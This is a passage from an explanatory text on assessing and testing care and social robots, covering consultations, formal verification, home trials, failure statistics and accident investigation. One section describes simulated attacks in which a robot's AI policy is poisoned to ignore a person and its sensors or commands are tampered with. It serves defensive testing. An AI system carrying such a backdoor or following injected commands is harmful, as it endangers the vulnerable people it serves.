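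The researchers first collected risks from published work and asked colleagues and a legal expert to check the list. They then held three two-hour online focus groups with 16 nurses in total. The moderators described how a nurse might use the robot, let participants prepare in smaller groups, and asked about undesirable consequences, reputation, relationships, privacy and independence. A physician on the research team also interviewed four patients in intensive care and four relatives, after showing them a short video.

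The sources overlapped considerably, but each made its own contribution:

- Nurses worried that the robot could break a bone if a patient's muscles resisted. They also pointed out that a colleague who turns a patient may notice a wound and mention it, which the robot can't do.
- Six of the eight patients and relatives brought up staffing. They feared that managers would count the robot as a carer and employ fewer people.
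- Published work supplied a risk that no participant raised, that the robot could make errors with certain groups of people. For example, it might misjudge the position of a patient's leg if her skin is black.
- The research team added that one defective part could make the whole robot useless, and that building and using it could damage the environment.

A healthcare researcher and an engineer entered the ethical risks in the project's central risk analysis. Nielsen and colleagues then turned the risks into requirements, for instance that the robot must work equally well with different skin colours, accents, and male and female voices. They also chose a way to verify each requirement, a step missing from the RoboTed tables. Engineers can test whether the sensors cope with different skin colours, and a lawyer can assess who is liable for a mistake, but only patients can describe what it is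 like to be moved by the robot.

The nurses' concern about safety is strong evidence for leaving room for open discussion, because they raised it even though none of the moderators' questions mentioned it. When each nurse could name up to three priorities, safety received ten votes, the effort of using the robot eight, and privacy one. The low vote for privacy doesn't show that a breach is unlikely, since nurses have no special knowledge of how the robot's servers work. But they do know how a machine that adds ten minutes to every task affects a busy ward, so engineers should give their opinion more weight on the effort of using the robot.

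The interviews may have missed some patients' worries, since they lasted only 13 to 26 minutes, covered other topics too, and included just one question about negative consequences. Someone in intensive care may also hesitate to criticise a project to a physician who works on it. Participants needed sufficient cognitive ability for an interview, but the nurses expected people with cognitive illnesses to be among those most likely to find the robot frightening. Researchers could try to include such patients by watching their reactions to a slow demonstration with a familiar nurse present, and stopping at the first sign of distress.

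The study shows that a team relying on any single source would have had a shorter list. Because the project was at an early stage and the participants had no experience with the robot, the study can't show that consultation made the robot safer.

### What experts and published work add

Experts can see problems that cut across many products. *Gathering Expert Opinions for Social Robots' Ethical, Legal, and Societal Concerns* (Fosch-Villaronga, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux, 2019) reports on four workshops held between 2015 and 2017. The 43 participants, including three moderators, came from fields such as robotics, law and therapy. Their concerns fell into five areas: privacy and security, legal uncertainty, the autonomy of robots, effects on employment, and the loss of human contact. Uncertainty and responsibility came up in all five areas.

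The specific examples are more useful to a designer than these headings. Some participants had worked with pet robots in group therapy, where only some parents had allowed the researchers to record their children. A consent form that works in a family home doesn't solve this, because a camera pointed at one child will often record another. One moderator suggested detecting falls from floor vibrations instead of images. In Rose's flat, a sensor under the floor would protect her privacy and be out of reach of the cleaner's disinfectant.

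The workshops can't show how widely experts hold these views. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues summarised notes, recordings and sticky notes without a systematic analysis, added their own opinions, and call the result a position paper. The participants were also positive about robots in healthcare, and the organisers thought this may be because they all worked in related fields. Workshops with people who build and study robots are good for finding legal gaps, but they can't replace consulting the people who will live with the robots.

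In *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 248 publications on robots in the care of older people. They sorted the hazards and opportunities according to whether these affect people receiving care, those providing it, or society. The main categories had 60 subcategories, which they divided into 141 and then 123 narrower ones.

Many features of a social robot can be both a hazard and an opportunity. Monitoring may let an old man stay in his own home, or it may feel like an intrusion. A robot that helps him use the bathroom may remove a source of strain between him and his daughter, but if she uses it to watch him, he may stop trusting her. A team has to know who will use the robot, for what and where, because it can't settle such questions by looking up the feature in a list.

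Some less prominent items concern care staff. A robot may interrupt a sensitive moment because it can't tell when to stay quiet. Families may take its presence as a sign of poor care. Staff may also have to clean the robot, which mattered a great deal in Rose's flat even though it sounds trivial.

The review leaves some conflicts unresolved. A robotic seal may calm a person with dementia partly because she believes it is alive, and the literature is divided on whether the benefit justifies the deception. A care home can use risk assessment to find out how often residents are deceived and how much calmer they become, but somebody still has to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable.

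Leineweber and colleagues searched for publications in February and March 2023, so the review doesn't cover later tests of toys and robots with language models. They didn't assess the quality of the publications, and for most of them only one reviewer did the analysis. After the first 100 publications, they mainly coded new points, so the results show the range of concerns but not how common each one is. They warn that much of the debate consists of "speculative hope and fear", and that claims about effects on quality of life currently lack sufficient evidence.

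They suggest in their review that simpler machines could do many of the tasks that publications on social robots give as examples, such as carrying objects or disinfecting door handles. Using these machines instead could avoid many of the hazards. Leineweber and colleagues caution, however, that even these tasks can involve social contact, since a carer who brings a glass of water may also stay for a chat.

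### Using stories to find circumstances that no checklist names

In *Teacher's Guide to 'Ethics in Social Robotics'*, Torras, who works on assistive robots, argues that formal prediction is difficult because people always find unforeseen uses for a technology. She therefore recommends imagining several possible futures and debating them. The guide accompanies her novel *The Vestigial Heart*, about a society in which people grow up with robot nannies and teachers.

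In one scene, a robot complains that its owner ignores its alarm signals and has put off its updates for months. Because he is an expert in the field, the robot assumes he knows what he is doing. Torras notes that he is presumably stricter about safety at work than with his own robot. A designer could easily miss this believable situation, because a checklist of risky users will probably include children and confused adults but not robotics engineers.

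Scenario writing describes a situation in enough detail for people to discuss what would happen next. Design fiction usually adds an object from the imagined future, such as an advertisement, an instruction manual or a news report, so that people can react to the product as if it existed. For Rose's robot, a team could write a letter of complaint from her daughter, dated two years after the launch: "Your robot messages me whenever Mum refuses a pill. She has started hiding them in the plant pot." The reminders and messages work and nobody has attacked the robot, but Rose is still not taking her medicine and her daughter now believes that she is.

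Writing a story can reveal a case where Rose wants to deceive the robot, because the writer has to give people motives. Guide words lead an analyst through the messages between Rose, her daughter and the robot, including a false report that Rose took a pill, but they don't provide a reason for Rose to deceive the robot.

Two of the studies above used scenarios. For their 2016 workshops, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues wrote three cases that mixed fact and fiction: an assistive robot for older adults, a robot for cognitive therapy and a flying robot for care. One case raised the question of what happens when a robot and a competent nurse disagree about what to do, which led participants to ask whether a robot could ever be certified as a nurse or doctor, and how it would affect a hospital's chain of command. Nielsen and colleagues found that an application scenario, along with enough time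 and a preparation phase, helped nurses discuss a robot they had never used.

This evidence is modest because neither team compared its participants with a similar group that had no scenario, and the same concerns might have come up without one. A vivid story can also make an unlikely event seem probable, and its writer can only draw on what she knows.

### Subjective ratings and interested assessors

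Winfield and Winkle accept that ethical risk assessment is subjective and may miss some risks. There are no agreed measures for overtrust or for the unease people may feel at an almost lifelike robot, and reactions differ between cultures. Winfield and Winkle recommend involving users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, with psychologists or social scientists to help ask the right questions and interpret the answers.

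More opinions will not necessarily produce a better rating. Suppose one assessor imagines a lonely only child and rates the risk of dependency on a toy as high, while another imagines a child with three sisters and rates it as low. A compromise of "medium" would describe neither child. It would be more useful to record both ratings and the reasons for them, much as Winfield and colleagues did with "L/M/H", and then design for the lonely child.

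Ratings are also easier to defend as a way to decide which hazards to examine first than as a reason to stop examining one. A team that rates a hazard as low should write down what evidence would change that rating, such as a parent reporting that her child won't sleep without the robot.

A more serious objection is that developers often assess their own products. RoboTed is hypothetical, so Winfield and Winkle could recommend removing its child-minding mode without losing any sales. A company that has spent a year developing such a mode has a reason to rate its risk as medium and add a warning to the manual instead. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that applying every mitigation might make a toy harder to sell, and they leave open whether companies could still earn an adequate return.

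Developers know things about their product that an outsider would take months to learn. Two of the people who assessed Purrble, Petr Slovak and Nikki Theofanopoulou, had published research on its design. The assessment still includes the possibility that a toy meant to relieve anxiety could cause it. It would be sensible for developers to write the first version of an assessment and for people who don't depend on the product's success to review it. Winfield and colleagues suggest sharing early assessments with user groups during later trials, and see value in a quality mark for responsibly designed robot toys. A mark would be more credible if the assessor published the hazards and the reasons for the ratings, because parents can't tell from a logo alone whether it is deserved.

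### Imagined problems, present problems and the right time to act

In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised ethicists for spending too much effort on technologies that might never arrive. He argued that they start by describing what would follow if something became possible, then soon discuss those consequences as if they needed attention now. Because people have limited time for ethical questions, imagined problems can take attention away from present ones. Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that issues should get attention according to their importance, whether they are present or future. She argued that if ethicists refused to speculate, new technologies would develop without their guidance.

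If a toy company had only one afternoon to consider ethics, the two positions would often lead to the same decision. A missing login check exposes children today and costs little to fix, so it should come before a debate about whether robots will one day have too much power over society, a hazard that also appears in the 2026 review. The positions differ more on harms that develop slowly. Researchers cannot yet study adults who spent their whole childhoods with a conversational robot, and by the time they can, millions of children may have had one. Roache's argument is stronger in such cases, as long as the team doesn't present a guess as a finding.

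A simple safeguard is to record whether each hazard has been observed in this product, observed in a similar one, or only imagined. Speculation can also reveal ordinary problems. Although RoboTed came from a science-fiction film, its assessment covered passwords and batteries.

Timing is another difficulty, as David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in the development of a technology, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so established that changing it is slow and expensive. The nurses in the PfleKoRo project could still influence almost everything about the robot, but had to imagine how it would behave. Purrble's assessors could examine a finished toy, but it was already on sale, and its fur could not be washed.

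Makers can reduce this problem by repeating the assessment as they learn more and by keeping early decisions reversible. Japanese participants in the expert workshops recommended Japan's *Tokku* zones, where researchers try out robots in realistic conditions and policymakers can use the results before the robots are widespread. A company could similarly test 50 robots in homes before it manufactures 50,000.

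Software that the maker can change remotely also helps, but families may already depend on the function that the maker wants to remove. A child-minding mode is easy to delete at the design stage. But if parents have bought the bear for that mode and arranged their working hours around it, deleting it could leave a child with nobody watching her.

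## Verification, simulation and home trials before release

Before a maker sells a robot, engineers can test some of the predictions from hazard tables and consultations by proving that the software follows certain rules, running the robot in a simulated home, or leaving prototypes with real people for a few weeks. Rose's fall alarm is hard to test with any of these methods, because the most important question is whether the robot would notice that she had fallen.

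### From household rules to a model

Care-O-bot is a robot butler with an arm, a tray and a touch screen. One operates in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, where guests in an experiment by Salem and colleagues poured orange juice into a plant. Sensors in the house detect things like an open fridge door or a person on the sofa.

*The fridge door is open* (Dixon, Webster and colleagues, 2014) applied formal verification to the robot's 31 standard behaviours. Each behaviour is a list of conditions followed by a list of actions. For example, if the fridge has been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot hasn't yet told anyone, it turns its light yellow, drives to the living room, turns the light white and says, "The fridge door is open!" It then offers the user options on its screen and records that it has given the alert.

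The robot carries out one behaviour at a time. Each has a priority from 0 to 90 and a setting that determines whether a higher-priority behaviour can interrupt it. The fridge alert has priority 60, so it can interrupt driving to the kitchen, which has priority 40. Nothing can interrupt the fridge alert.

Dixon and colleagues translated these rules by hand into a model for the model checker NuSMV. Each state in the model records the robot's situation at one moment, including its location, the colour of its light, the sensor readings, the current behaviour and the steps already completed. The household rules determine which states can follow which. The robot could reach 130,593 states.

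The engineers then give the model checker a property, a statement that should be true of every possible sequence of states. The program either confirms the property or finds a sequence that breaks it, called a counterexample. The model checker checks every sequence, including rare ones that a few hundred trials of the real robot could easily miss.

The result is only as reliable as the model. Dixon and colleagues left out delays of 60 seconds or less and divided a one-hour wait into 15-minute steps, because finer timing would have made the model larger. They also acknowledge that translating rules by hand can introduce errors. If someone mistypes a priority, the proof will apply to the mistyped rules, not the robot's actual ones. Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016) automated the translation in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, but they first had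 to describe the robot and its surroundings in Brahms, a language for modelling how people and machines work together, so human error was still possible.

### What the model checker found

Dixon and colleagues checked seven properties, each in about 6 to 12 seconds. Three were true and four were false. These are some of them:

| Property | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If the fridge is open and the robot hasn't told anyone, it will eventually go to the living room and say so | False | A more urgent behaviour, such as answering the doorbell, may take its place |
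| The same, once the robot has selected the fridge alert | True | Nothing can interrupt the alert |
| If the user chooses "go to kitchen" on the screen, the robot will eventually be in the kitchen | False | A more urgent behaviour may come first or interrupt the trip |
| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray will go up and the software will record this | True | Nothing can interrupt the movement |

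The researchers had predicted all seven results. The study is therefore good evidence that model checking works on real household rules, but it doesn't show that the method finds hazards its users hadn't thought of.

The team's earlier paper, *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant* by Webster, Dixon and colleagues, proved several properties using a model in which a simulated person was the only source of unpredictability. The doorbell never rang, and only one behaviour could be triggered at a time. The 2014 model allowed the sensors to change at any moment and included priorities and interruptions. None of the properties proved in the earlier model held in the new one, because the earlier proofs had assumed a house with fewer unexpected events than most homes have.

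The opposite assumption, that sensors can take any value at any time, can also mislead. The model then includes cases such as a doorbell that never stops ringing, and an engineer has to decide whether a counterexample of that kind matters.

In the list of priorities, the five o'clock medicine reminder has priority 50 and can be interrupted, so an open fridge or a visitor at the door could cut it off. It would be worth checking whether the robot then returns to the reminder, which Dixon and colleagues don't report doing. A nurse would probably think of this sooner than an engineer, and the model checker might take only seconds to test it.

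### Proving that an alert follows a fall

For Rose's robot, a maker might want to prove that whenever the robot detects a fall, it sends an alert within 60 seconds. In temporal logic, which is a notation for statements about time, this is:

□ (fall_detected → ◇≤60 alert_sent)

The square means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond with its subscript means "at some point in the next 60 seconds". In the logic that Dixon and colleagues used, the diamond has no deadline, so an alert sent days later would satisfy it. A deadline requires a model with clocks. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes earlier work that modelled robots with clocks, using a tool called Uppaal.

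Such a model could reveal that Rose's groans restart the robot's 30-second wait for an answer. The model checker would find a sequence in which she groans after 25 seconds and again after 50, so that a minute passes without an alert. The designers could then stop her groans from restarting the wait.

But the proof doesn't cover falls that the robot fails to detect. An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If disinfectant has ruined the sensors, "fall_detected" never becomes true, so the property still holds while Rose lies on the kitchen floor. A robot with no fall sensors would also pass. So would one that sends an alert every minute, because the property doesn't forbid false alarms.

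The maker could try to prove a stronger property:

□ (rose_on_floor → ◇≤60 alert_sent)

The model has to include the sensors' reliability. If engineers allow for sensors missing a fall, the model checker will immediately produce a counterexample. The proof may succeed if they instead assume that the sensors never miss one, but it then depends on an assumption they still need to test.

Statistical model checking is a compromise that runs a model many times with random events and estimates how often the property holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensors notice 95% of falls and that the robot delivers an alert in time for 99% of the falls it notices. The property would then hold for about 94% of falls. This estimate is more useful than "true" or "false", but the figure for the sensors has to come from tests of real ones.

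*Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* also observes that most formal verification in robotics deals with the robot's internal structure. This is understandable, since engineers have written rules for the robot's behavior but have no such rules for the person using it. As a result, the proofs tend to cover the part of the system that its makers already understand best.

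Proofs can also become outdated. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) points out that home assistants such as Care-O-bot may learn new behaviours after deployment, and a proof about 31 behaviours doesn't cover a thirty-second. For another autonomous system, the paper recommends runtime verification, in which a monitor checks the system's behaviour while it operates. A monitor in Rose's robot could sound a siren if no alert followed within 60 seconds of a detected fall. This would help if a newly learned behaviour delayed the alert, but not if the sensors missed the fall.

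### Simulated falls and simulated intruders

A simulator can test the robot's sensing because the engineers decide when Rose falls. They build a virtual flat, place a virtual robot in it and connect the robot's actual software. The simulator generates the camera's images, the software responds, and the simulator calculates how the robot moves. If the virtual Rose is on the floor and no alert follows, the engineers know that the robot missed a fall, even though its log has no record of one.

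Engineers can repeat the simulation thousands of times with different lighting, furniture and falls, drawing situations from hazard tables, without injuring anyone. However, a simulated fall may be neater than a real one, and a simulated camera lens has no film of disinfectant unless somebody adds it. Engineers should therefore compare some of the results with falls that trained performers stage on mats in front of the real robot.

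Simulation can also include an intruder. An extra program between the simulated sensors and the robot's software can change data on the way. VicOne (2026), the robot security firm, describes scenarios with four kinds of tampering, which could look like this in Rose's flat:

- Manipulated visual input: the camera feed repeats a recording of an empty kitchen.
- Hijacked command: a false instruction sends the robot to the bedroom while she is calling from the kitchen.
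- Poisoned AI policy: someone has trained the decision-making software to ignore a person in a red cardigan.
- Exploited connected interface: the home hub falsely reports that she has pressed "I'm fine".

The engineers would run each fall twice, once with the original data and once with the altered data, keeping everything else the same. If the robot sends an alert only in the first run, the tampering caused the missed alert in the second.

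This shows what an attack would do to Rose, but not whether anyone could carry it out. Security tests do show that, so using both methods could help a maker decide which of two flaws with the same severity score to repair first.

In August 2026, VicOne released a free extension that adds such scenarios to Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator. The company based them partly on an exercise it had run at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, where researchers tried to change robots' behaviour by attacking their AI models, cameras, cloud services, communications and built-in computers. Sixteen teams recorded 25 solves, covering every core challenge except one that involved cryptography and firmware. The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026) adds that the robots at the event included Reachy Mini and LeKiwi.

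Several teams may have solved the same challenge, so the 25 solves may cover fewer than 25 challenges. VicOne doesn't give the number of challenges or failed attempts in its announcement, so the success rate is unknown. Organisers also normally design such challenges to be solvable, whereas a product may not contain a comparable flaw. The exercise supports VicOne's general point that an attacker can change a robot's behaviour through many components, but it can't show how vulnerable robots on sale are. VicOne also sells a fuller version of the testing tool, so it benefits if robot makers believe they need one.

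The announcement and the news report also give no example of a maker that used the extension and found a dangerous fault. The idea is still sound, and a maker can apply it without VicOne's product by altering the data in its existing simulator.

### Hobbit in the homes of 18 older people

Hobbit is a mobile robot with an arm and a touch screen. It is mainly meant to prevent and detect falls, but it can also pick things up from the floor, give reminders, play games and lead fitness exercises. *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajones, 2023) describes a trial in which 18 people in Austria, Greece and Sweden each had one of five Hobbit robots at home for three weeks between April and August 2015. The participants were 75 to 90 years old and lived alone.

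The team had already run laboratory studies and two pilot trials in Vienna, the second lasting two weeks, and had repaired many faults, but the robots still failed often. Participants used the robots for 268 days in total, excluding the introductory period and days when the robots were switched off. The table shows how some of the functions performed on those days.

| Function | Days fully working | Days partly working | Days not working |
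|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | 208 | 39 | 21 |
| Call the robot | 192 | 48 | 28 |
| Emergency function | 155 | 82 | 31 |
| Calendar reminders | 18 | 147 | 103 |
| Pick up an object | 14 | 87 | 167 |

Bajones counts a partly working day as half a working day, which raises his reliability percentages. His method puts the emergency function's reliability at 71% in the first part of the trial and 76% in the second, but the function worked fully on only 58% of days overall. Half credit may be fair for a game that sometimes freezes, but it doesn't suit an emergency alarm, because a person who has fallen needs every part of it to work.

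The usual description of the trial also makes the robots' running time sound longer than it was. Bajones, Fischinger and colleagues (2018), in *Hobbit*, refer to 371 days of autonomous operation. The later table lists a total of 374 days, but the robots were switched off for 75 of those days and the team was still introducing them for another 31.

The robots raised 555 emergency calls in the 16 homes that the researchers analysed, and participants raised another 94. No real emergency occurred, so each robot raised an average of about 35 false alarms in three weeks, or more than one a day. Many came from the fall detector. Others came from the fitness programme, during which the robot mistook exercise movements for an emergency gesture.

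This problem may be solvable. Another prototype is a robot vacuum cleaner that looks for people lying on the floor and speaks to them before calling for help. It caused one false alarm during six months in older people's flats.

The trial can't show how many real falls Hobbit would have missed, because nobody fell. It covered eighteen people for three weeks each, or about one person-year, so the researchers could have expected only about one fall even if every participant usually fell once a year. Staged falls would provide the missing evidence much faster. One participant had already noticed a weakness that needed no trial to confirm, saying that if they were lying on the floor, "I wouldn't be able to press the red SOS-button."

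### What appeared only in the homes

*Results of Field Trials with a Mobile Service Robot for Older Adults* (Bajones, Fischinger and colleagues, 2019) covers trials in 16 households, and the later thesis describes the problems in detail. Some were ordinary faults that the laboratory tests hadn't triggered. When participants reached for the touch screen, the robot often mistook the arm movement for the "come closer" gesture and then had two commands to deal with. The team later reproduced the fault in the laboratory and suggested having the robot wait up to a fifth of a second after the gesture in case a touch followed.

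This fault shows why a simulator can miss a common event. If the virtual user waves only when she wants the robot to approach, her gestures will never be ambiguous. Somebody had to see a real person reach for the screen during the trial before engineers could add that movement to the simulator.

Another fault was better suited to formal verification. Sometimes a message that the robot had finished speaking got lost between two parts of the software, so the robot waited for it indefinitely and couldn't continue. A model would quickly reveal this sequence, but only if it allowed any message to be lost. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* mentions an earlier study that checked a small Kobuki robot for this kind of lost information.

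Many other problems arose because participants didn't understand what the robot was doing. When it left its charging station without explanation, some cancelled the action and missed the help it was about to offer. Some asked it to fetch objects they hadn't yet taught it to recognise. At times the robot left to recharge in the middle of a game. The software probably followed its rules in most of these cases, so proving that it did wouldn't have helped the users.

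For the second part of each trial, the team programmed Hobbit to offer to return the favour after every interaction, even if the user had only sent it to recharge. Participants soon became very annoyed. The researchers reduced the number of offers during the trial, and later participants no longer noticed the behaviour.

The home trials also exposed practical problems that a short laboratory visit wouldn't. Participants complained about the robot's size, the heat and noise of its fan, and a screen that was too bright for a bedroom at night. An owner might switch off such a robot at bedtime, and it then couldn't detect a fall on the way to the bathroom.

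After the trial, ten of the 16 people analysed had more negative attitudes towards robots and two had more positive ones, as measured on a scale about emotions in dealing with robots. Bajones concludes that the trial caused insecurity and anxiety. That conclusion seems too strong, because the scale doesn't measure anxiety in general and the study had no comparison group. Participants' fear of falling and confidence in their own abilities didn't change significantly. The result is still a reason to ask about distress in future trials, especially since the robot was supposed to make people feel safer and none of them said it had.

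### The homes that the trial left out

The Hobbit team chose homes where the robot had a reasonable chance of working. It excluded people with advanced dementia, a pacemaker or pets that moved freely, and homes with stairs, high doorsteps or carpets that couldn't be removed. In the remaining homes, the researchers took away some carpets, mirrors, cables and furniture, and put ramps over thresholds.

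This was sensible for a prototype that might have hurt someone. But the dog, the mirror and the rug edge listed in the hazard table for Rose's flat would all have been removed before the trial began. Participants could also telephone a member of the team at any hour, and technical staff visited when the robot broke down. The results therefore come from a supported robot in a prepared home, and it would probably do worse in an ordinary one.

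Researchers also have to choose between more homes and longer stays. In 2018, two companion robots spent a week each in 20 older people's homes in Erfurt, Germany, with no supervisor present. A week in many homes helps researchers find awkward furniture and bad WiFi, but it gives people less time to grow careless, dependent or bored. Even Hobbit's three weeks were short compared with the years an owner might spend with a robot.

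The first customers can become participants in a trial too. The robotics company 1X describes the first deliveries of NEO, its humanoid for the home, as a learning stage that uses remote operators. This is more candid than presenting an unfinished robot as finished, but remote operation makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a robot works for 1,000 hours without hurting anyone, and an operator controls it for 300 of them, mostly when it is struggling. The other 700 hours are easier, so they don't show what the robot would do in difficult moments without help.

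1X could reduce this problem by counting autonomous and remotely controlled hours separately and recording why each operator took over. If an operator stops the robot just before it knocks over a kettle, the intervention should count as a failure of the autonomous system, even though nobody was burned. Remote control also needs its own security and ethical assessment, because it lets a stranger see into the home, and an intruder who gained access to an operator's account could do the same.

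### What 1,000 hours without harm can show

If a robot has run for 1,000 hours in people's homes without causing harm, its true rate of harm could be zero, or it could be fairly high and the lack of harm was luck. The rule of three, a simple calculation, gives an upper limit on that rate.

Assume that harmful events happen independently, at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is then e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a trial with no harmful events would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

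e^(−*rn*) = 0.05

*rn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 hours without a harmful event, the upper bound is 0.003 harmful events per hour, or about one every 333 hours. If the maker sells 10,000 robots and people use each for two hours a day, that makes 20,000 hours of use a day, and 20,000 × 0.003 = 60. The trial result is therefore compatible with up to 60 harmful events a day, although the true number may be much lower.

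To bring the limit down to one event a day across the fleet, the maker would need 60,000 hours without a harmful event. Five robots used for two hours a day would take more than 16 years to accumulate those hours, and fifty would take 600 days. If a harmful event did occur, the maker would need even longer, because one event in *n* hours raises the limit from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

If a robot detects 300 staged falls in a row, the same arithmetic gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/300, or 1%, on the proportion it misses. A laboratory could complete this test in a few weeks, but the result would apply only to the kinds of falls staged.

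The Hobbit trial had no emergencies in 268 days of use, so the rule gives an upper bound of 3/268, or about 0.011 a day. For 10,000 such robots in daily use, that bound would allow about 110 emergencies a day. Some would have happened without a robot, but the trial provides no way to separate those from any that the robot would have caused.

Even these figures are too optimistic if the assumptions are wrong, and several usually are. The calculation treats 1,000 hours in one flat the same as one hour in each of 1,000 flats. If a robot is dangerous only around dogs, the thousandth hour in a flat without a dog provides no evidence about that danger. Counting homes instead of hours would be more cautious. With no harm in 18 randomly chosen homes, up to about 15% of all homes could still have some feature that leads to harm. The Hobbit homes weren't chosen randomly, so the true share could be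 higher.

The rate also has to stay the same. The Hobbit team changed the robot's behaviour during the trial, and a commercial maker may update its software every month. After an update that affects movement or alarms, the earlier hours are weaker evidence about the new version. Restarting the count of hours would be too strict after a spelling correction, but a maker that never restarts it will eventually cite hours from a version it no longer sells.

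Trials also reveal only the harms that people notice and report. If people report only one harmful event in ten, 1,000 hours with no reported harm give a bound of 0.03 instead of 0.003, and the fleet could have up to 600 events a day. Falls and burns are hard to overlook, but a breach of privacy could go unnoticed throughout the trial.

Attacks violate nearly all the assumptions. Attackers have little reason to target five prototypes in a research project, so trial hours without an attack show mainly that nobody tried. Once 10,000 robots are in homes, an attacker has much more to gain, can wait for a suitable moment and may use one flaw against all of them at once. Attacks are therefore neither independent nor constant in rate, and no number of trial hours without one can put an upper limit on how often they will happen. A maker has to rely on security tests and on designs that restrict what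 an intruder could make the robot do.

New settings cause a similar problem without any malice. A robot that has spent 60,000 safe hours with healthy 80-year-olds may go to a family with a toddler, or to someone with dementia who doesn't remember what the robot is. A maker could begin with homes like those in the trial and add other kinds a few at a time, counting the hours for each kind separately. Five hundred robots used for two hours a day would reach 60,000 hours in two months, but they would already be in 500 homes.

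## Accident investigation and reporting after release

Some hazards appear only once a robot is in hundreds of homes. Other makers can avoid repeating the harm only if the robot kept a record, somebody worked out the cause and published it, and the makers act on the findings. If Rose's retirement complex had thrown her robot away and bought another brand, nobody would have learned that the weekly disinfectant damages sensors, and the cleaner would have used it on the new robot too.

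### Learning kept apart from blame

Aviation has had national accident investigators since 1915, and Winfield and colleagues use it as a model in their 2020 framework for social robots. Investigators ask what happened, why, and what has to change to prevent a recurrence. They don't decide who should pay or lose their job. In aviation, people may use the information from a major investigation only to improve safety, not to punish staff or bring claims against a company.

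This rule exists because much of the evidence comes from people who may be partly at fault. The cleaner told Rose's investigators that she wiped the whole robot with disinfectant. If she had expected to be sacked for it, she might have kept quiet, and the investigators would not have known what damaged the sensors. The rule makes things harder for Rose's family, who would have to seek compensation separately and would probably need the same data to do so.

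Most investigations in aviation and healthcare concern small incidents and near misses, and take days or weeks. The English health service receives more than two million incident reports a year, of which about 50,000, or roughly one in 40, involve moderate or severe harm or death. Hospitals therefore have many chances to notice a weakness before it badly hurts someone. Rose's robot had been losing its connection to the hub on and off for a day. If someone had treated the first dropout as a near miss, they could have repaired the link before she climbed on the chair.

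Winfield and colleagues propose a team of five: an independent lead investigator, independent experts on human-robot interaction and on robot hardware and software, a senior manager from the place where the accident happened, and a senior engineer from the robot's maker. An accident with a toy might also call for a child psychologist. The manager and the engineer know things nobody else does, but in Rose's case the manager ran the complex that ordered the disinfecting, and the engineer's company designed the alarm. It might be safer to interview them as witnesses than to let them help write the conclusions.

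It was also unclear in 2020 who would appoint such a team. No country that Winfield and colleagues discuss had an investigation branch for social robots. In England, a care home could report an accident to the care regulator or the workplace safety regulator, but Winfield and colleagues doubted that either had the expertise. After an accident at home, a family could only call the manufacturer.

### Working back from the missing alarm

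To find out why an accident happened, Winfield and colleagues use why-because analysis, a method that Peter Ladkin and others developed. Investigators start with the accident and work backwards, linking each event to its causes. They include things that should have happened but didn't, such as an alert that was never sent. For each proposed cause, they ask whether the result would still have occurred without it.

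Rose's case has two accidents, her fall and the robot's failure to raise the alarm. The table applies the test to the second one, changing one thing at a time:

| What if... | Would the robot have raised the alarm? |
|---|---|
| the hub connection had worked? | Probably, using the sensors around the flat |
| the cleaner hadn't used disinfectant? | No. The robot might have detected the fall, but its calls went through the hub |
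| Rose had worn her bracelet? | No. Its signal went through the hub |
| the robot had been close enough to hear her? | No, for the same reason |
| the robot had had its own mobile connection? | No. It still wouldn't have known that she had fallen |

The last row shows a weakness in the investigators' top recommendation, because a backup mobile connection alone would not have brought anyone to Rose that day. It would have helped if the robot had also used it to tell an engineer that the hub was failing, which is the second recommendation, and the engineer had come in time.

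The test also casts doubt on ranking the advice about disinfectant last. Once the robot has its own connection, the hub can no longer cut off its communication, and whether anyone comes may depend on the sensors that the cleaner wipes every week. Investigators should therefore repeat the test with their recommendations in place. Three other recommendations in this case were a landline for the hub, more sensitive microphones and a daily reminder to wear the bracelet.

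### What an ethical black box would record

This analysis requires a record of what the robot did, because nobody was watching it. Aircraft carry flight recorders for this purpose. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a draft open standard for a similar recorder in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. They call it "ethical" because they consider deploying a social robot without one irresponsible.

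Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. Each entry includes the date and time. The suggested default is to log motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, a camera image every ten seconds or less often, and commands as they arrive. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest ones.

For Rose's robot, the log could include its WiFi status, the position of its wheels, its spoken requests for help and the reason for each decision to move, but all of these fields are optional in the draft. The only required fields are the entry's size, date, time and checksum, and the time on the robot's clock. A maker could therefore comply with the draft without recording anything useful to investigators.

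The draft is also better suited to investigating accidents than break-ins. It has a field for the text of a command but none for who sent it, so an intruder's "halt" would look the same as the owner's. It has no standard fields for logins or software updates, though makers can add their own. Each entry has a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, which reveals accidental damage. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, so an intruder who edits an entry could recalculate it. For robots like Eiliko, much of the evidence would be on the company's servers. A recorder inside Hollister's robot would have stored the cruel sentences but not the change of settings that produced them.

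Winfield (2022) describes *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* as incomplete and asks for comments. The draft covers which data to store and in what format, but leaves open questions such as who may read the data.

### Staged accidents with real investigators

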